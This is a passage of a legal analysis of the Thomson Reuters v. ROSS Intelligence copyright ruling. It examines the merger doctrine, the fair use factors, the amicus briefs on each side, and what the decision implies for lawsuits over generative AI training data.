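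Defendants will also point out that generative models create new expression, which ROSS's tool never did. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court protected a rap group's parody of a Roy Orbison song partly because the parody added something new. Madigan thinks lower courts took this idea much too far. He cites law professor Jiarui Liu's study of fair use decisions before *Warhol*, which found that when courts considered a use transformative, they went on to find fair use 94% of the time. In Madigan's view, *Warhol* ended this by making clear that new expression is not enough and that the copier needs a justification for taking the work. The rappers had one because they needed to borrow from Orbison to mock him. Madigan argues that AI companies have no valid justification for copying on such a scale, so even a finding that training is transformative would at best make the first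 factor neutral.

Madigan is right that *Warhol* made this defence harder. But the 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges may have been more willing to call a use transformative if they already thought it was fair.

ROSS's justification for copying was easy to reject, because it could have had its training questions written from scratch. The developer of a large language model can't commission enough new text to train on. But it could buy licences for some of what it needs, so the argument about justification soon becomes one about whether licences are available.

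One argument against ROSS does apply fairly directly to generative AI. ROSS said that its use was transformative because it converted headnotes into numbers that a machine could process. A fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told the court that this only translated the headnotes into another language. If that made a use transformative, he wrote, "any mass digital processing of text would automatically qualify". Generative models also train on text in numerical form, so on his reasoning their developers can't rely on the conversion either. Most of them, however, would rather base their defense on what the model can do after training.

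### Competing with the people whose work was copied

ROSS's use was commercial and took customers from Westlaw. Companies that sell access to generative models are commercial too, and Madigan argues that their output competes in the same markets as the works they copied. He cites the US Copyright Office, which concluded in May 2025 that using vast numbers of works commercially to make competing content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially when the developer got the works illegally. The Office also acknowledged that some training could be transformative.

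Madigan's inference depends on what "compete" means. ROSS sought Westlaw's subscribers and won a few of them. Some generative products compete in the same way. If an advertising agency cancels its subscription to a photo library and pays instead for an image generator trained on the library's pictures, the library has lost a customer just as Westlaw did, and the panel's reasoning applies with little adjustment.

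A novelist is in a different position because her book is one of millions in the training data, and she probably can't name a reader who gave it up for a chatbot. To show that the model competes with her, she has to argue that it competes with novels in general, which is close to the music groups' theory of market dilution. The panel's account of ROSS's advertisements and prices doesn't support that step, but Madigan endorses it in the Hudson paper, where he lists dilution among the harms that courts can properly count, again citing the Copyright Office.

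The panel's finding on competition may also have made it easier to discount the small difference in purpose it was willing to grant ROSS. Madigan says that, in general, the more transformative a use is, the less its harm to the market matters, and vice versa. A generative AI company could therefore have a more transformative purpose than ROSS and still lose if it took enough business from copyright owners. This follows from *Warhol* at least as much as from the ROSS decision. By the same reasoning, a highly transformative model that took little business from anyone would have a good defence.

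### Copying that the public never sees

Bibas found for ROSS on the third fair use factor, the amount copied, because no headnote reached its customers, but ROSS still lost. The Copyright Alliance's round-up highlighted an argument from the fifteen copyright professors who supported Thomson Reuters. They argued that intermediate copying has no automatic exception, even when the final product doesn't infringe, and cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a case defendants usually rely on. They warned that a broad exception "would swallow the fundamental rule of copyright protection". The Alliance called this a critical point for courts hearing other AI cases.

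This is the best-supported step in the Alliance's argument, because the result alone shows that a company can keep every copied word from the public and still have no fair use defence. The other factors can outweigh the absence of copied text in the output, as they did in ROSS's case. An AI company that filters its chatbot's answers so that they never repeat a book would be in roughly ROSS's position on this factor, and a company without good filters would be worse off. Still, the result doesn't show that hidden copying is usually unfair. The Second Circuit let Google copy whole books because what the public saw was no substitute for them, so the argument still depends on competition with the copied works.

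The second factor, the nature of the copied work, slightly weakens the position of generative AI defendants. Bibas decided this factor in ROSS's favor by contrasting headnotes with novels and paintings, the kinds of work that many plaintiffs suing generative AI companies create. ROSS lost even though the two less important factors favored it, and a developer that trained on fiction would probably have at most one of them in its favor.

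### Licences for training data

The last part of the Alliance's argument depends least on what an AI system produces. In the Hudson paper, Madigan took Bibas's finding of an "obvious" potential market for AI training data as the case's main lesson for generative AI. A developer that trains without paying has to prove that it did not harm that market.

A developer can avoid the same licensing fee whether its system returns court opinions or composes sonnets. This is the best reason Madigan and the Alliance offer for applying the case to generative AI, even though ROSS's tool was not generative. The RIAA and NMPA made the same point to the Third Circuit, and the Copyright Alliance said that every court hearing an AI infringement case should recognise it.

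But the argument relies more on Bibas's reasoning than on the panel's. In summarising the holding, Montgomery-Reeves relied on direct competition and similar purpose, and did not mention a market for licences. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own search tool on the headnotes, so it was already using them much as ROSS wanted to. Most novelists don't use their books that way, though their publishers may be able to point to licences they have sold.

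*Texaco*, the case about photocopied journal articles that the Alliance cited in the licensing part of its 2025 brief, is a partial answer to the charge that the licensing argument is circular. The Second Circuit counted the publishers' lost fees because they already sold permission to photocopy through a clearing house. It limited the principle to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". So a fee counts when people already pay it or soon will, not merely because an owner would like to charge it.

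On that test, a record label with a catalogue to license is in a strong position, much stronger than that of a blogger whose old post no AI company would ever have asked to license. Models trained on the open web use the work of a great many people like that blogger. Madigan's claim that the fourth-factor analysis applies to "most" generative AI cases may be true of the cases copyright owners have filed, since large publishers and labels brought many of them, but it is less likely to be true of most of the works in the training data.

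### The Alliance's first brief after the ruling

On 29 October, three weeks after Madigan's article, the Alliance took the argument to court in a brief filed in the combined copyright suits against OpenAI in New York (Copyright Alliance, 2026). The brief supported the copyright owners, who were opposing a request for summary judgment that OpenAI and the other defendants had made to Judge Sidney Stein.

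In that brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that AI training does not serve a transformative purpose, and that a finding of transformative use would not settle the matter. It cited the ROSS decision on one page, as part of this argument, and *Warhol* on eight. It did not cite the ROSS decision in the section on licensing markets, even though Madigan had earlier considered the case most valuable on that issue. Perhaps it didn't need to, because *Texaco* binds Judge Stein and Third Circuit decisions don't. Using the ROSS decision to argue about purpose also fits the panel's opinion, because purpose was one of the two grounds that Montgomery-Reeves named in her summary.

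The Alliance listed several deals as evidence of a licensing market, including The New York Times's with Amazon and those of Universal and Warner with Stability AI, a maker of image and music generators. It also listed OpenAI's 2023 agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, which are awkward for OpenAI because it says it may train on news articles without paying. However, some of the listed deals pay for uses other than training. Axel Springer's also let ChatGPT show users summaries of its articles, and Getty Images's agreement with the search company Perplexity was for displaying pictures in search results.

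The Copyright Alliance opened its brief by telling Judge Stein that courts decide fair use case by case. Earlier decisions may be instructive, it wrote, but "they do not dictate the outcome", even where the facts or the technology are similar. It was arguing against OpenAI's reliance on Google Books and other older decisions that favoured technology companies. OpenAI can make the same argument about the ROSS decision, and more strongly, because the technology in that case was not similar. Judge Stein also has many other opinions to consider. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counted 55 amici in the case besides her own organisation, the Authors Alliance, which had filed a brief against the theory of market dilution.

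## The Authors Alliance's objection that the court got merger wrong

On 2 October 2026, three days after the Third Circuit's decision, Dave Hansen criticized the ruling in the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), whose title continues "The Court Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Courts apply the merger doctrine when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, so his objection about merger is, in effect, that the ruling lets Thomson Reuters own sentences that should be free for anyone to use.

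The Authors Alliance is a nonprofit of more than 3,000 academic and creative authors, according to LawNext's *No One Can Own the Law* (2025), and it campaigns for fair use and the spread of scholarship. Its members own copyrights, but scholars also spend much of their time restating facts and summarising other people's work. A ruling that makes short factual summaries easier to own gives them a little more protection as writers but also a little more legal risk when they do research. The Authors Alliance (2025) had already filed an amicus brief for ROSS, which raised concerns about artists who sketch famous paintings to study them, students who translate passages for practice, and researchers who copy material to extract facts, as Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* (2025) reported.

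The arguments LawNext lists from that brief are all about fair use. The Alliance argued its position on merger in its blog, starting with Bibas's ruling in February 2025.

### How many other wordings are enough

Bibas rejected ROSS's merger defence because "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions". Two days later, the Authors Alliance answered in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) that this "misunderstands the merger doctrine", appealing to the nature of human language. The objection is a good one, because almost any sentence can be reworded. If an alternative wording were enough to defeat merger, the doctrine would hardly ever apply to text.

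Hansen seems to think the panel repeated Bibas's mistake. He illustrated his post with a variation on the picture from the 2025 one, and hoped the series would end with "only three judges getting merger doctrine spectacularly wrong". (Counting Bibas, it is already four.)

In the Alliance's view, a court should ask whether other people still have enough good ways to state the point once one publisher owns its version, not just whether another wording exists. This is close to the Third Circuit's own test in *Silvertop v. Kangaroo* (2019), under which merger applies when there are "no or few other ways of expressing a particular idea".

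The brief by Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025) relied on that test. The group, six developers of legal research tools represented by a Stanford Law School clinic, acknowledged that its members compete with Thomson Reuters. They accepted that language sometimes offers more than one way to convey an idea, "especially if an author is willing to engage in verbal gymnastics". But they argued that such alternatives don't count, because a Westlaw editor has to be brief and faithful to the court. *Silvertop* is an awkward case for them because the court rejected merger for a banana costume on the ground that there were many other ways to make a costume look like a banana.

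Merger is also a separate question from originality. A judge decides originality by asking whether anything the editor did was creative, but merger depends on how many other ways to express the idea remain for everyone else. An editor might think hard about a sentence, and so pass *Feist*'s test, and still end up with one of only three sensible ways to put the point. At the June hearing, Montgomery-Reeves asked ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, why a headnote that condenses a full paragraph was "not sufficiently original", according to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026). Thomson Reuters could win on originality and still lose on merger.

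### One headnote and its alternatives

The real headnotes are under seal, but the hypothetical one that Judge Bibas based on *Feist* is enough to test the argument. Here it is, piece by piece, beside the Supreme Court's sentence.

| The Supreme Court's sentence | Bibas's headnote |
|---|---|
| "Original, as the term is used in copyright," | "Originality, for copyright purposes," |
| "means only that the work was independently created by the author" | "means that the work was independently created" |
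| "(as opposed to copied from other works)," | (nothing) |
| "and that it possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity." | "and has some minimal degree of creativity." |

Some of the imaginary editor's cuts aren't improvements. The Court set a minimum, and cutting "at least" makes that a little harder to see.

An editor had other choices. The Supreme Court itself put the point differently on the next page of *Feist*, where it wrote that "originality requires independent creation plus a modicum of creativity". An editor could also have written:

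- A work is original if its author did not copy it and was at least slightly creative in making it.
- Copyright protects only works that their authors created independently and with some creativity, however little.
- A work that its author copied, or made with no creativity at all, is not original.

All of these are accurate and far shorter than Westlaw's usual limit of 800 characters. Bibas's headnote uses about 125. So brevity, at least by Westlaw's standard, leaves an editor many ways to word a headnote.

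But whether these count as different ways of expressing the same idea depends on what the idea is. If it is what *Feist* says about originality, an editor could write about the two-part test, the low threshold, or the rule that hard work earns no copyright, so the number of possible headnotes is very large. If the idea is only the two-part test, the list above is a fair sample, and there may be a dozen more versions that differ by more than a synonym.

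If the idea is the two-part test in the terms that later courts quote, Bibas's headnote merges with it, or comes very close. A lawyer who wants to cite *Feist* will look for "independently created" and "minimal degree of creativity", so a headnote without those phrases is less useful to her. Once both phrases have to appear, the headnote's writer can choose almost nothing except the words that join them.

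Bibas wrote about "points of law from judicial opinions" in general, which can easily be expressed in many ways. The developers wrote about stating a specific principle from a specific case concisely and faithfully, which is hard to do in many ways. Neither description is wrong. For most headnotes, a description between the two seems best for separating the rule from its wording, because a researcher needs the rule. Where courts have settled on a formula, the developers' narrower description is fairer.

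The strength of the merger argument also depends on the type of headnote. Westlaw's guidelines, as Montgomery-Reeves quoted them, let editors explain either "what the law is in the abstract" or the result that the law compels on the facts. Bibas's example is of the abstract type. An editor writing the other type might say that a telephone company had no copyright in the names, towns and numbers in its white pages. Another editor might mention the alphabetical order, or the rival publisher that copied the listings. Because editors choose which facts to include, the merger argument gets weaker as a headnote includes more of them.

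This suggests that merger should defeat the copyright claims in some headnotes and not others. Bibas looked for copying headnote by headnote, but he rejected merger for all of them in a single sentence. Even someone who thinks he was right about most of the 2,243 headnotes could reasonably want a fuller explanation.

By contrast, the Second Circuit revived a dispute over a diamond-price list because nobody had yet established how the plaintiff made the list or whether the prices could be expressed in only one way, according to Stanford Fair Use's *Rapaport v. Nivoda*. The ruling shows that merger can depend on facts about how someone made the work. But that case was at a much earlier stage, before the parties had gathered evidence, so it doesn't establish that Bibas needed a jury.

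### Whether a headnote states a fact

The price-list case also depended on whether the list reported market facts or the plaintiff's expert opinion. ROSS's supporters described headnotes as facts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a brief with the American Library Association, the Internet Archive and others that headnotes "simply restate individual points from judges' opinions with no meaningful creative contributions". Three academics, Brian Frye, Jess Miers and Mateusz Blaszczyk, went further, telling the court that Westlaw's headnotes "consist entirely of uncopyrightable facts about the judicial opinions they describe", as Practice Source reported.

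The developers compared Westlaw's editors to census takers, who record a population but don't create it. They also cited a Third Circuit precedent, *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), in which the full court denied protection to a hardware maker's part numbers. Samuel Alito, then a judge on that court, wrote that any creativity in the numbering would defeat the system. The developers thought the same of headnotes, since an editor who got creative with a point of law would risk misstating it.

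This is their best precedent, but Westlaw's guidelines leave editors an important choice of wording. Two clerks who apply the same numbering system to the same screw will produce the same number, while two careful editors who apply Westlaw's guidelines to the same opinion will probably write different sentences, even if neither is trying to be original, because a headnote can be accurate in many different wordings.

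Whether a headnote states a fact also depends on the opinion. If a judge writes "we hold that" followed by a clear rule, reporting the rule takes little judgment. But lawyers often disagree for years about what a case decided, and an editor who states its holding in two lines has taken a position. Thomson Reuters can press this argument only so far, because its customers pay for headnotes they can trust to report the law rather than an editor's theory of it.

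The Alliance's 2025 post, relying on the unredacted evidence, called headnotes verbatim copying "along with some basic paraphrasing of facts". This is probably an unfair description of the 2,243 headnotes ROSS lost on, because their wording clearly differs from that of the opinions.

The developers' answer to Bibas's sculpture comparison has the same difficulty. They said an opinion is marble that the judge has already carved, so the editor is more like an artist who reproduces details of a finished, public-domain sculpture as faithfully as possible. This analogy is better than Bibas's for a headnote that copies a judge's sentence, but it works less well when the editor has combined parts of a paragraph and rewritten them.

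The Authors Alliance also compared headnotes to recipes. In *Publications International v. Meredith* (1996), another appeals court refused to protect lists of ingredients and cooking directions, even though the directions for a dish can be worded in more than one way. The case helps ROSS because it shows that a choice of wording doesn't always make a functional text copyrightable. However, the court treated the recipes as procedures, which the Copyright Act explicitly excludes. A headnote describes what a court decided, which isn't a procedure in the same sense.

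The Authors Alliance's last argument on merger was that Westlaw would not "default to copying or closely paraphrasing" if it had many ways to state a point. This doesn't follow, because an editor with ten options may still keep the court's language as the safest one.

### What editors choose

Thomson Reuters's side replied that these arguments underrate the editor's contribution. The American National Standards Institute (2025), which coordinates the writing of technical standards, filed a brief with six standards organisations. They pointed to editors' choices about "what issues to highlight, how to describe them, and how to classify them". The panel gave similar reasons when it found the headnotes original.

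Judge Emil Bove made the point at the hearing with ROSS's own example. ROSS's reply brief had compared a headnote with a passage from the *Seymour* opinion to show how little Westlaw had changed. Bove noticed that ROSS had needed two ellipses to line them up. The editor had taken three sentences from a paragraph, removed the citations and condensed what was left. Bove said that "even in that, there is discretion", though the parties were discussing it as a straight copy. Davies conceded that there might be discretion but said the goal was to track the opinion as closely as possible.

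Bove was right that somebody had to decide what to leave out, but this may not have involved much selection. Davies said that the *Seymour* headnote was one of ten in a five-page opinion. At two headnotes a page, an editor is covering nearly all the important points rather than picking a few. The developers would say that any trained lawyer would have picked the same ones.

Evidence about rival publishers could settle this. LexisNexis told the court that its headnotes often differ from Thomson Reuters's for the same opinion, which makes them the equivalent of the other banana costumes in *Silvertop*. If LexisNexis's editors stated the same points of law in different words, the difference is very strong evidence against merger. If they chose different points, it supports the argument about selection but doesn't show that any one point can be worded in many ways. A court would need to compare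 the two publishers' headnotes for the same opinions to know which they did.

ROSS cited *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), in which the Second Circuit found that West's case reports lacked even a modicum of creativity. The precedent is weaker than it sounds because the company that wanted to copy those reports planned to remove West's headnotes first. The court was therefore judging only what remained, such as details of the lawyers and the later history of a case.

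### Thin protection

Several of ROSS's supporters also made a fallback argument. The EFF argued in its brief that any copyright in headnotes is "extraordinarily thin", according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). A thin copyright protects against little beyond exact or nearly exact copying. In such cases, the Ninth Circuit requires the copy to be "virtually identical", and ROSS asked Bibas to apply that rule. He declined to adopt the test by name but said he applied its underlying idea that the less protectable expression a work has, the closer a copy must be to infringe.

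Thin protection would remove much of the danger that merger exists to prevent. If Thomson Reuters could stop people only from repeating the headnote in the table nearly word for word, anyone could still use the other versions below it. But thin protection probably wouldn't have saved ROSS on headnotes like that one, which Bibas's imaginary memo question repeats almost word for word.

Heather Meeker, a copyright lawyer who filed her own brief for ROSS, proposed a different limit. In LawNext's summary, she argued that headnotes could be protected at most as part of Westlaw's whole database, not as 2,243 separate works. A copyright in a collection covers how the publisher selected and arranged the contents. Davies told the panel that ROSS had copied 0.08% of 28 million headnotes, and someone who takes so small a part of a collection may have taken very little of its selection or arrangement.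 Bibas's holding that each headnote is also a copyrightable work in its own right rules out this limit. That holding makes merger matter so much, because owning a single sentence about what *Feist* means is harder to defend than owning the arrangement of 28 million headnotes.

### Who owns a statement of the law

EFF and its allies objected more broadly that the law belongs to the public. They and several other groups quoted the Supreme Court in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020): "no one can own the law". Public.Resource.Org, which won that case, joined EFF's brief. Public Knowledge's *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence Amicus Brief* explains that the groups wanted to apply the government edicts doctrine, which keeps official statements of law free of copyright, to "judicial opinions and their distilled holdings".

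The "distilled holdings" are the problem. In *Georgia*, the Supreme Court called the government edicts doctrine "a straightforward rule based on the identity of the author". It covers works that judges and legislators write as part of their jobs, and the standards organisations pointed out that Westlaw's editors are neither. These organisations have a stake in the doctrine because governments often write private technical standards into law. One of them, ASTM, gets about 70% of its revenue from selling standards.

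They also had an old case almost exactly on point, *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), in which someone who had copied the reports of the Illinois Supreme Court argued that the official reporter's headnotes were public property. The U.S. Supreme Court found "no ground of public policy" for denying the reporter copyright in his own contributions. In *Banks v. Manchester*, decided the same year, it had refused protection for an Ohio court's opinions and the summaries that came with them, because the judges had written both. So anyone may copy a summary written by a judge, but one written by an editor may be private property, even if the content is the same. *Callaghan* makes it very hard to argue that the public owns every summary of a case, even if one finds this rule unattractive.

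The practical objection is stronger. Frye and his co-authors wrote that ROSS's contractors did the same thing "lawyers do when preparing briefs like this one": they read headnotes and turned them into statements of law. If that is infringement when ROSS does it, a lawyer who borrows a headnote's wording for a brief would also need a fair use defence, though hers would be much stronger than ROSS's.

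Montgomery-Reeves gave the main answer at the hearing. When Davies said that trivial changes should not take an opinion away from the public, she asked how Westlaw was taking it away, and whether ROSS couldn't have written its questions from the same opinion. He agreed that it could have. Copyright, unlike a patent, also allows independent creation, so someone who read *Feist* and wrote Bibas's headnote word for word, without having seen it, would not infringe.

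That is a good answer in principle, but proof could be a problem. Bibas inferred copying from LegalEase's access to Westlaw and from how closely its questions matched the headnotes. Most American lawyers have access to Westlaw or something like it. When a point has only a few good wordings, careful people working from the opinion alone will sometimes match the headnote by accident, so the resemblance is poor evidence of copying. Merger protects those people without making them prove where they got their words.

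### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides agree that anyone may copy the opinions, and neither denies that originality needs only a little creativity. On merger, they disagree about which constraints a court should consider when it counts the alternatives.

Merger should depend on how freely other people can state the same rule. ROSS's supporters treated Westlaw's instructions to its editors, including the one to follow the court's language, as limits on how the rule could be worded, which makes the alternatives look few. But Westlaw chose that instruction, and a publisher shouldn't lose or strengthen its copyright by adopting a house style. Other people don't have to follow Westlaw's guidelines, although any lawyer will want to be accurate and will often need the court's key terms.

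On that approach, Thomson Reuters should win on headnotes that restate an opinion in the editor's own words, and lose on those that keep a court's formula and trim the text around it. Because of how Bibas selected the 2,243 headnotes, most are probably of the first kind. The second kind is more likely to be among the thousands of headnotes still awaiting trial, but Bibas granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment against the merger defence without limiting it to the 2,243. Unless a higher court revives the defence, ROSS may be unable to use it on the headnotes where it is strongest.

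## The objection that the ruling damages fair use

In the headline, Hansen also accused the court of doing "a disservice to fair use". The fair use complaint affects many more people than the merger complaint, because anyone who copies a work while making something different may need the fair use defence. The Authors Alliance had already explained its worries in its amicus brief of 29 September 2025, a year before the panel ruled. The brief therefore attacks Bibas's opinion rather than the panel's, and some of its criticisms fit the panel's reasoning better than others.

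Its central argument is about intermediate copying, since ROSS's customers never saw a headnote.

### Competing users and competing uses

The Authors Alliance told the court that Bibas had confused "competing users with competing uses". Both companies sold legal research, but Thomson Reuters gives lawyers headnotes to read, while ROSS used them to train a program on the statistical relationships between questions and answers.

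Suppose a mapmaker copies a rival's maps to teach software to recognise roads in satellite photographs, then sells maps that the software has drawn. No line on the new maps comes from the old ones. The Authors Alliance wants courts to ask what the copies were used for, which here was training software, and people don't buy maps for that. The panel asked what product the company was making, which here would be maps, the same as its rival. This disagreement is about law, so more evidence about ROSS would not settle it.

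The Authors Alliance warned that Bibas's approach would endanger some famous fair uses. The rappers who parodied Roy Orbison were in the music business, as he was. Documentary makers arguably compete with the owners of the archive footage they use, and literary critics write for people who read the books they quote. These uses would be at risk if working in the same industry were enough to lose the first factor, but the panel also relied on a highly similar purpose. A parody has a different purpose from the original song because it mocks it.

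Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tool on its headnotes, which is a further problem for the idea that ROSS used them in a new way. At the June hearing, ROSS's lawyer argued that the law is "not a market protection system", according to the Third Circuit's transcript. Montgomery-Reeves asked in response whether Thomson Reuters hadn't also used its headnotes for training. The Authors Alliance described only what human readers do with headnotes. It could reply that editors write them for those readers, but ROSS's use is harder to call distinct when Thomson Reuters was already training on them.

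### What the software cases allowed

The critics rely mainly on precedents about reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade copied the code of Sega's game cartridges to work out what a cartridge needed to run on Sega's console, then wrote its own games to sell for the console. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use.

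*Sony v. Connectix* is even more useful to ROSS. Connectix copied the software inside Sony's PlayStation while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code, but customers could use it instead of buying a PlayStation. The Ninth Circuit called the program "modestly transformative" and still found the copying to be fair use, accepting that Sony might lose some sales. So a company can copy a rival's work in private and use what it learns to take the rival's customers, even if its product is only modestly transformative.

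Bibas distinguished these cases because they involved computer code and because the copying was necessary. The Authors Alliance answered that the subject didn't matter. It argued that Connectix won because its purpose in copying was "gaining access to the unprotected elements" of Sony's software, and that ROSS likewise wanted only the unprotected relationships among legal terms.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, criticized the necessity test more sharply within hours of Bibas's ruling. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, he called the test "undercooked" because whether copying is necessary depends on how generally one describes the goal. His example was *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court found Google's copying fair. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform, so that programmers who knew Java could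 easily write apps for Android phones. It needed the code if its goal was to suit those programmers, but not if its goal was to make a smartphone, since other companies' phones worked without it.

Sag is right that a court can make almost any copying look necessary or unnecessary by choosing how to describe the copier's goal. But Bibas's test has precedent in *Sega*, where the Ninth Circuit allowed copying when taking the program apart was the only way to reach its ideas and the copier had a legitimate reason for wanting them. People can't readily read the code in a cartridge, but the judicial opinions ROSS used were in plain English, and it was already paying LegalEase to write questions about them. Even if its goal is described generously, as "obtain a large set of good legal questions matched with answers", ROSS could have met it without the headnotes, though probably more slowly and at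 greater cost.

*Google v. Oracle* also helps ROSS less than Google's win suggests. The code Google copied stayed in its finished product, so the case offers little guidance on copying that doesn't appear in the final product. The Supreme Court stressed that this kind of code is functional and further from the core of copyright than most programs are. Headnotes are functional in the looser sense that lawyers use them as a tool, but they are still prose written for people to read.

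### Hidden copying outside software

The Authors Alliance listed several cases to show that courts excuse intermediate copying of other kinds of work. In one, scholars copied an entire unpublished manuscript to study it, and published only summaries and short quotations. In *Chapman v. Maraj* (2020), the rapper Nicki Minaj, whose legal surname is Maraj, experimented in private with a Tracy Chapman song while seeking permission to use it. In a 2009 case about Turnitin, which checks student essays for plagiarism, the company turned each essay into a digital "fingerprint" to compare with others. The courts found that the copying in all three cases was fair use.

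Turnitin's work was technically much like ROSS's, since both companies turned text into data for a machine to compare rather than for people to read. Sag thought Bibas should have discussed the Turnitin case, along with the Google Books and HathiTrust decisions. But Turnitin doesn't sell essays or take readers away from the students who write them.

Two of the listed cases are closer to ROSS's commercial position because they involved businesses that wanted a rival's or supplier's data. In *BellSouth v. Donnelley* (1993), a publisher used BellSouth's yellow pages to produce a competing directory. The court decided that the publisher had taken nothing original and so hadn't infringed. It didn't need fair use to excuse the copying, although the Authors Alliance presented the case as a fair use ruling. The case would help ROSS argue that headnotes aren't original, but ROSS has lost that argument.

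In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a company wanted property data that local officials had entered into a copyrighted database program. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the company could even copy the protected arrangement of the data if it had no other way to extract the data. That condition is a serious problem for ROSS because it already had the public-domain material it wanted to search.

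In the cases that were about fair use, the copier generally either wasn't competing with the owner or had no practical way to reach the unprotected material without copying. ROSS was competing with Thomson Reuters and had a practical way to reach that material without copying. Critics can fairly say that courts have never made this pattern a general rule, and the panel's ruling may push the law towards one. But the pattern explains how ROSS could lose even if *Connectix* and the Turnitin case were decided correctly.

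The Authors Alliance made a stronger argument about consistency. Bibas had counted the secrecy of the copying in ROSS's favour under the third factor only, and the group thought it should count under the first as well. But the first factor is largely about why a company copied something, which secrecy doesn't explain. Texaco lost even though its photocopying was also internal.

### How both sides use Warhol

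In *Warhol*, Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. His foundation later licensed one of the portraits to a magazine for an issue about Prince. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines. The Supreme Court ruled against the foundation on the first fair use factor because the portrait and the photograph served substantially the same purpose in that transaction, and the foundation had no good reason for using her photograph in particular.

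The Authors Alliance reads the Supreme Court's Warhol decision as requiring courts to examine the specific use of a work instead of the general business of the people involved. The Supreme Court considered the magazine licence and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits. On this reading, a court should examine the use of headnotes in training and leave aside ROSS's wider plan to sell legal research.

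Thomson Reuters's side relied on the outcome, in which a commercial user with much the same purpose lost. Neither reading fully settles ROSS's case. The magazine printed the disputed picture and its readers saw it, so the Supreme Court didn't need to decide whether a copy that stays inside a company shares the purpose of the product it helps to build. The panel did have to decide that question, and the critics have most reason to attack that part of the ruling.

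The critics also relied on *Warhol*'s exception for copying that has some other justification. *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, reported that courts have since demanded a clear reason for copying beyond a "transformative" purpose. The Authors Alliance offered one, citing *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which the Second Circuit wrote that courts have accepted copying that "rendered a valuable service to the public", mostly where the public couldn't see the copy. ROSS made court opinions easier to find, and the Authors Alliance added that more competition would lower prices for individual researchers and for nonprofits that represent people with little power.

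These are real benefits of ROSS's product, but they don't explain why ROSS needed Thomson Reuters's sentences. Montgomery-Reeves's opinion quotes evidence that the memo drafters used headnotes because they were "an easy way" to frame questions. That reason looks much like the one the Supreme Court described in its parody decision, which said that a copier has a weaker claim to fairness if it borrows merely "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh".

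The Authors Alliance had a stronger argument about the licence that Thomson Reuters refused to sell. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose, 2 Live Crew had asked for permission and been refused, and the Supreme Court said this did not count against them. Otherwise people who ask first would be worse off than those who don't. ROSS's request therefore shouldn't have counted as bad faith, and the case against ROSS is just as strong without it.

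### Why both sides claimed UpCodes

In April 2026, two months before the hearing, the Third Circuit decided a fair use case that seemed to help ROSS. UpCodes, a for-profit company, had posted building standards online without permission from their publisher, ASTM. Local governments had made the standards part of their building law by referring to them. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reported that the judges thought UpCodes was likely to win on fair use and pointed to a 2023 decision by another appeals court in a similar case brought by ASTM.

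ASTM had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have made UpCodes take the standards down during the case. The trial judge refused after limited evidence-gathering. According to Stanford's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, he found that publishing the standards to give people access to the law was transformative even though it was partly commercial. He thought it reasonable to copy whole standards because the law had adopted them whole, and he called the evidence of market harm equivocal at best. The Third Circuit upheld his refusal.

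On 27 April the court told ROSS and Thomson Reuters to explain how the *UpCodes* decision affected their case. Both answered on 11 May, and Xira's *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* (2026) describes the two briefs. ROSS said that it and UpCodes were both for-profit startups that had built a research platform using an industry leader's material without a licence. It argued that *UpCodes* requires courts to judge the purpose of a use objectively, whereas Bibas had relied on ROSS's intention to make a competing tool easier to develop. ROSS said its use might be even more transformative than UpCodes's because it turned text into training data.

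Thomson Reuters replied that UpCodes could not have told people what the law required without copying those particular standards. ROSS already had the opinions, which contain the law, and copied something else. Xira reports that UpCodes also gave the standards away. ROSS, by contrast, advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw and, according to Thomson Reuters, told potential customers it would "bring an end to Westlaw contracts".

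ROSS had a stronger argument than UpCodes about what the public saw, because UpCodes displayed every word it had copied and ROSS displayed none. But Thomson Reuters had a stronger argument about the reason for copying, and I expect most judges to care more about that, since the court had treated access to the law as the whole purpose of UpCodes's use. Headnotes have no legal force, and lawyers can read an opinion without them.

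ROSS's complaint about intentions is harder to dismiss, because the panel summarized its holding by saying that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor", which sounds like a finding about what its executives hoped. But the panel also had evidence of what ROSS did, including its advertisements and prices, and could have found from that evidence alone that ROSS was selling a rival product.

### Disputes about harm

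ROSS argued in its May brief that Thomson Reuters had conceded it had no evidence of actual market harm, with no documented lost subscribers and no lost revenue it could trace to ROSS. Thomson Reuters pointed to customers who had switched and said ROSS's chief executive had acknowledged this. The panel accepted that some law firms had switched. This dispute is about one small company's sales and has little to do with the future of fair use.

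The two sides also disagreed about which market to examine, a legal question. Bibas considered the market for legal research platforms. ROSS and the Authors Alliance said he should have considered only the market for headnotes, and ROSS proposed asking what share of Westlaw's revenue came from them. They had a good reason to insist on the narrower market, because the same law firms might have left Westlaw if ROSS had trained an equally good program on questions written from scratch. Thomson Reuters would then have lost the same money without any infringement.

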